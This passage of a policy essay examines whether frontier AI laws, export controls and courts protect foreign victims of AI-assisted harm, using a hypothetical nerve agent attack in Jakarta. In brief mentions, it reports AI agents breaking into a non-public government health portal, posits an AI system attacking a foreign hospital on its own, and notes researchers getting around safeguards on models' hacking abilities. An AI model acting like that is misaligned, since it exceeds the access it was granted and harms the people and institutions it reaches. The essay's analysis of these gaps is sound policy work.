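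A provincial hospital with no security staff might be unable to keep such an intruder out, and its government may have no specialists to send. The main problem here is that nobody can recall the weights, even if the victims count under the law's territorial limit and threshold.

A foreign government's security service could license a model, use it to identify 200 dissidents, and then kill them one at a time over a year. The American definitions would probably exclude these deaths even if the victims lived in Los Angeles, because the deaths wouldn't arise from a single incident and human officers would do the killing. The AI Act has a different exemption, for systems used solely for national security. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch argues that authorities must justify this exemption case by case.

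If a law counts only domestic casualties, the developer whose model helped the Jakarta attackers may not have to report the attack at home. A harm threshold can have the same effect. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a non-public Australian government health portal. SB 53 would probably not have required a report even if the portal had been in Sacramento, because a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. LawAI notes that OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the incident.

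Even if a report reaches California, foreign governments may not receive it. The law lets officials pass it to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

### What the victims' country can do

Indonesia could prosecute the Jakarta attackers for murder, terrorism and the use of a chemical weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its 193 member states to outlaw chemical weapons on their own territory and to apply the ban to their citizens anywhere, and Indonesia passed a law for this purpose in 2008. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also requires members to prohibit and prevent biological weapons, but it has no inspectors.

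The American laws that implement these treaties apply to some people who help with attacks abroad. An engineer in San Francisco who knowingly taught the Jakarta attackers to make a nerve agent would commit a federal crime, even if every victim was Indonesian. If a model taught them and nobody at the company knew, the company would probably not be guilty because of that lack of knowledge, regardless of where the victims were.

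The victims' country can also regulate foreign developers directly. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests that British law could apply to companies whose systems might have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom.

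If Indonesia passed a similar law, it would have authority on paper over a developer in San Francisco, but its power to enforce the law would depend on whether the developer had staff, assets or valuable customers in Indonesia. A market of more than 280 million people gives Indonesia some leverage. A small, poor country would have much less, and almost none over a company that publishes its model weights and does no business there.

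### Foreign victims in American courts

Families of the Jakarta victims might prefer to sue in the United States, where the developer keeps its money and records. The US Supreme Court closed one route in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). Followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement, had sued Cisco under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law. They alleged that the Chinese government had persecuted them using surveillance technology developed by Cisco. An appeals court allowed the case to proceed in 2023, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision on June 23, 2026.

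Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, held that courts may not create new rights to sue under the statute. The Court reasoned that such claims inherently affect foreign policy and that only Congress has the power to create rights to sue. *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block, says that three historically recognised claims remain. They come from an 18th-century list of violations of safe conduct, offences against ambassadors and piracy, none of which describes a nerve agent attack on a city.

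One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. The Court held that the act allows claims against someone who "subjects" another person to torture, but not against those who assist. A foreign official who tortured dissidents identified by a licensed model could still be liable, if the victims could bring the official before an American court. The company that supplied the model would not be liable under the act.

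*Cisco* did not abolish ordinary negligence claims under state law, and victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting are already suing OpenAI in California. But courts may apply the law of the place where the harm occurred, which Tran lists among the difficulties of compensating victims across borders. A California judge might then have to decide the Jakarta case under Indonesian law.

American judges can also dismiss a case that a foreign court could hear more conveniently. In 1984, a gas leak at a plant run by Union Carbide's subsidiary in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A federal judge in New York dismissed the victims' claims so that they could be heard in India, where most of the witnesses and evidence were, and the Indian government settled them for $470 million in 1989. Victims of an AI-assisted attack might have a better argument for keeping their case in California, because the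 developer would have made its decisions about training and safeguards there.

Federal law gives victims of international terrorism a separate right to sue, but only if they are American. If an attack in Jakarta killed an American tourist and an Indonesian, only the American's family could sue under this law. Even that family would have to show much more than the attackers' use of the developer's product. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack in Istanbul by letting the group use their platforms.

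Bills in New York and Rhode Island would make some suits against AI developers easier. According to an article that LawAI republished, they cover AI conduct that would be a crime or a civil wrong if a human did it. The developer would be liable, however careful it had been, if no user or intermediary had intended the conduct or acted negligently. This might help victims of an AI system that attacked a foreign hospital on its own, but it wouldn't help the victims in Jakarta, because the users there intended to kill.

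### The June 2026 controls on advanced models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly block only foreigners, so it disabled the models for everyone. A second letter on June 26 exempted certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5.

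The government lifted these controls on June 30 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026), Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either family of models.

The order was meant to protect American security. It followed reports that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. One of its two legal grounds was the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. As a side effect, the order kept the models away from anyone planning an attack in Jakarta while it lasted.

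The order also meant that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that such access is becoming part of national cyber defence. An Indonesian power company that used Fable to find flaws in its systems would have lost that help, while attackers could still use open-weight models. The loss may have been small in June, since basic security failings still accounted for most successful break-ins.

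Lawyers questioned whether the government had the authority to issue the order, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. The government's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented, but adds that the department fairly regularly sends companies private letters requiring a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. A narrower letter like these could plausibly stop a developer from serving a group suspected of making nerve agents, wherever the group intended to use them.

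In November, the government returned to controlling hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Its stated aim is to protect US national security and foreign policy interests. The rule mentions Indonesia only as one of five countries from which buyers might divert advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips there, unless the recipient is an American company that meets certain conditions.

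### How export controls treat open weights

The November rule also removed the export category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The Biden administration had created that category in January 2025 for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but nobody enforced it. The category did not cover open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A developer could therefore have published its weights worldwide without the licence it might have needed to send them to one company in Jakarta. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exclusion for leaving most open development outside the controls.

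The government's voluntary review of new frontier models has a similar exemption for open-weight models from American companies, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). In August, the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. That seems the more useful approach, because the best time to reduce the risk is before publication. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work only at the right points in the supply chain.

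Older export controls cover technical information about weapons, some of which a frontier model can probably produce. According to a separate article in Just Security, these rules suit the transfer of a fixed document between known parties but fit poorly with a model that can write unlimited answers for anonymous users around the world. If the Jakarta attackers hid their identities, neither the developer nor the government might know that an export had occurred.

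### Exporting AI that the EU bans at home

The AI Act lets companies export some systems that they may not sell in the EU, because its prohibitions cover only systems placed on the EU market or used there. AlgorithmWatch calls this a dangerous loophole. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) identified the problem before the Act passed. It cited exports such as facial recognition that a French firm sold to Shanghai's Public Security Bureau and a tool for analysing facial expressions that a Dutch firm sold to China's Ministry of Public Security.

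Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* accused legislators of "a flagrant double-standard" during the AI Act negotiations. The criticism is fair of the Act itself, but a separate EU regulation on dual-use exports covers part of the gap. It lets authorities require a licence to export surveillance technology that a buyer may use for repression or serious violations of human rights. It also covers exports intended for chemical or biological weapons, mainly when the exporter knows of that use or the authorities have warned the exporter about it.

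The Act's bans cover practices such as social scoring and some uses of biometric identification, so this gap matters more for victims of repression than for victims of a nerve agent attack. An exported system could still contribute to deaths if police used it to find people whom they then killed.

### Missing rules and weak enforcement

The table separates harms that no specific rule covers from those where a rule exists but may fail in practice.

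| Conduct | Existing rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Killing people in Jakarta | Indonesian criminal law and weapons law | Enforcement: the police may not find the attackers |
| Knowingly helping the attackers from the United States | US weapons laws | Enforcement: prosecutors must prove knowledge |
| Giving weapons information to foreigners through a model | US export controls on technical information | Enforcement: users can be anonymous |
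| Selling a frontier model only outside the EU | Probably none in the AI Act | Missing rule |
| Exporting a system that the EU bans at home | None in the AI Act; dual-use rules cover some surveillance | Partly missing rule |
| Publishing an American model's weights | State duties to assess risk, but no licence requirement specific to weights | No limit on publication; copies are permanent |
| Supplying a government that kills dissidents | Some export controls and state negligence law | No federal claim for aiding torture under the laws in *Cisco* |
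| Not telling a foreign government about an attack there | State duty to tell an "appropriate" authority about imminent danger | No clear duty to tell that government |

A new harm definition would do little about the problems in the first three rows. Indonesia would benefit more from laboratories that can identify a nerve agent quickly and from faster access to evidence held by American companies. Addressing the problems in the other rows would require at least some change in the law, although a ban on publishing model weights would be hard to enforce once a copy had left the country.

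### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear law has already had to deal with a definition of damage that didn't specify where the damage must occur. The 1963 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage makes the operator of a nuclear installation exclusively liable for an accident, whether or not it was at fault. The original text had no article on territorial scope, and lawyers generally took it to exclude damage in countries that had not joined.

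The Chernobyl accident in 1986 showed how little the nuclear liability treaties did for foreign victims. Radioactive material spread across Europe, but the Soviet Union belonged to none of the treaties and paid other countries no compensation. In 1997, governments adopted a Protocol that extends one of them, the Vienna Convention, to nuclear damage "wherever suffered". A member may still exclude damage in a non-member country, but only if that country has its own nuclear installations and does not offer equivalent benefits in return.

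Few countries have accepted the wider rule. The 1963 convention had 48 parties in January 2026, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Burkina Faso steps into nuclear era* (2026). The Protocol took effect in 2003, but only about 15 countries had joined it by the early 2020s. Russia belonged only to the convention, and the United States and China belonged to neither. In 2022, changes to a separate treaty with mostly western European members extended its coverage to some non-members.

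The precedent shows that legislators can specify in a few words whether the victims' location matters. It is weaker evidence that many governments will agree to do so. But California could act alone by adding "wherever they are located" after "more than 50 people" in its own law.

Nuclear compensation rules would be harder to copy for AI because a reactor has one operator at a known site, while several companies may have adapted an AI model before someone misuses it. Tran considers strict liability, directing claims to a single party and shared compensation funds as principles that AI law might borrow. But Tran doubts that countries competing over AI would easily cooperate on them, and proposes no specific institution.

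### Comparing three remedies

A clause that counts harm anywhere in the world would have few drawbacks and would settle the argument over the Jakarta attack. It would do less to close the other gaps, as the table shows.

| Gap | Count harm anywhere | Attach conditions to exports | Notify the affected country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sold only abroad | Helps only if the law covers the sale | Strong, if the developer must use the same tests and safeguards as at home | Helps once someone discovers a plot or an attack |
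| Open weights in a state with little capacity | Little effect | Little effect after publication | Some help, if the warning comes early |
| Foreign government using a licensed model | Little effect, because other conditions exclude most of these deaths | Useful if the supplier can audit use and end the licence | Could warn the government responsible |
| Foreign incident that nobody must report | Strong above the threshold | Useful for licensed models | Strong, even below the threshold if the duty has a lower one |

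Export conditions, such as audits and incident reports, would work better for sales to companies than for sales to intelligence services. The June order shows the danger of making such rules too broad. A government that suddenly cuts off every foreigner's access also excludes people it might want to protect, and gives them a reason to switch to open-weight models with fewer safeguards.

Nuclear law offers a precedent for notification too. Soviet officials said nothing publicly about Chernobyl for two days, until after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Within months, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a country to tell others promptly about an accident that may affect them. More than 120 countries have joined, far more than have accepted the Protocol on liability, which suggests that governments are more willing to share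 a warning than to pay for damage abroad.

California is reconsidering its reporting rules under an executive order that calls for recommended amendments. LawAI proposes that developers report any death or serious injury to which a model materially contributes in one of the catastrophic-risk categories. This would cover a nerve agent attack that killed 30 people. The proposal would let officials share reports with the federal government and other states, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. Adding them would be a small change. EU regulators can already share some of this information with their American counterparts.

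A notification duty would need exceptions. A report might describe a security flaw that the developer has not yet fixed, which a government receiving the report could exploit. If a government's security service had used the model to kill dissidents, notifying that government would alert the people responsible. The home regulator could decide whom to tell in such cases, with a presumption in favour of prompt warning when an attack threatens the public.

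The best two measures to adopt first would probably be counting harm wherever it occurs and notifying the affected country. Neither requires a developer to withdraw a model from a foreign market. Export conditions could do more to prevent an attack, but they are harder to design and enforce.

### Objections to counting harm worldwide

One objection is that each country can protect itself. Indonesia has its own police, courts and legislature, and Indonesians may accept different risks than Americans do in exchange for cheaper or more useful AI. On this view, a Californian regulator should not decide what is safe for Indonesians. The objection has some force against export conditions, which could deny Indonesians a product that their government allows. It is much weaker against a duty to report, which gives Indonesia information and leaves the decision to its government.

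To protect itself, a country also needs some power over the developer. Caputo and colleagues recommend that the United Kingdom rely where possible on credible assurances from foreign regulators, because no country can supervise every developer. This works only if each regulator takes foreign victims seriously. An American assurance that a model is safe would be of limited use to Britain or Indonesia if it covered only American deaths.

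**Facts about attacks abroad are hard to establish.** A California regulator cannot inspect a crime scene in Indonesia, and a foreign government may hide or exaggerate the number of victims. American courts can still try such cases. In 2001, a New York jury convicted four men over the bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, which had killed 224 people. But those targets were American, and the FBI had sent hundreds of staff to investigate, which a small state office could not do for every foreign attack.

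An incident report needs less evidence than a criminal conviction. The regulator only has to know that casualties exceeded 50 and that the model probably contributed. Forward-looking duties don't require a foreign investigation.

Most people accept some version of the claim that governments owe more to their own citizens than to foreigners. In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), the philosopher Robert Goodin observes that governments sometimes treat their own citizens worse. A state may conscript its citizens but not foreigners abroad. It may take its citizens' land for a public project, with compensation, but not land in a neighbouring country. Special ties therefore seem to strengthen some duties, such as the duty to provide welfare, and weaken others, such as the duty not to impose certain harms.

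Goodin explains special duties as a way of dividing up general duties that everyone owes to everyone. A crowded beach is safer with an assigned lifeguard than with hundreds of swimmers all trying to rescue the same person. Similarly, people are usually better protected if each state has primary responsibility for its own citizens. If a person has no state, or their state cannot protect them, the responsibility falls back on others.

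Goodin's account supports giving Indonesia primary responsibility for policing Jakarta. It gives much less support to an American regulator who ignores deaths there, because the United States is best placed to supervise an American developer. Indonesia cannot easily inspect that company's tests or order it to keep records. Assigning the task to the developer's home government would follow Goodin's reasoning fairly closely, even though it would protect foreigners.

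A critic could reply that nationality matters in itself, not just as an efficient way to assign tasks. In *The Ethical Significance of Nationality* (1988), David Miller argues that sharing a nationality can give people special obligations to one another. If so, a government might justifiably spend more to save its own citizens than to save foreigners. The home government also isn't itself killing people in Jakarta, so Goodin's point about imposing harm applies only indirectly.

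A legislature that values foreign lives much less than domestic ones could still require a company to report an attack that killed hundreds of people abroad. If a law gave each foreign casualty a quarter of the weight of a domestic one, the 200 deaths in Jakarta would count as 50, and any higher weight would put the attack over the threshold. At a tenth of the weight, the Jakarta attack would count as 20, but one that killed more than 500 people would qualify. No existing frontier AI law uses such a discount, and it would be unpleasant to write into a statute.
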